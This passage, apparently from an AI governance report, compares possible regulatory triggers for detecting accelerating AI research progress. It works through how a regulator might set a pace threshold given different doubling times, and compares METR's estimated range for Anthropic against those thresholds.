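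### Triggers that could replace a feedback alarm

A trigger based directly on the pace of progress could replace the growth-exponent alarm for starting a response. It needs less data. One year of scores after the change was enough for METR's main analysis to rule out an unchanged pace, while a reliable test of the exponent could take 18 months even if capability doubled every four months. The pace trigger would also detect a one-time speed-up, which the exponent alarm misses.

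Automation metrics and TasteVal are less suitable as sole triggers. AI could do nearly all of a company's research without speeding it up much if computing power limited the number of experiments. Progress could also accelerate dangerously while people still chose every experiment. Crossing a threshold on either measure would be a good reason to test for feedback more often or to bring in evaluators with access to the company's records.

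A feedback estimate would still help to set the trigger on pace. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the pace below five times its historical level and needs six months to slow a company down. If the pace doubles every year, the regulator must act when it reaches 3.5 times the historical level. The trigger falls to 2.5 times if the pace doubles every six months, and to 1.25 times if it doubles every three months. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, lies below the first trigger, includes the second and lies above the third, so whether the regulator should already act depends on how quickly the pace is doubling.
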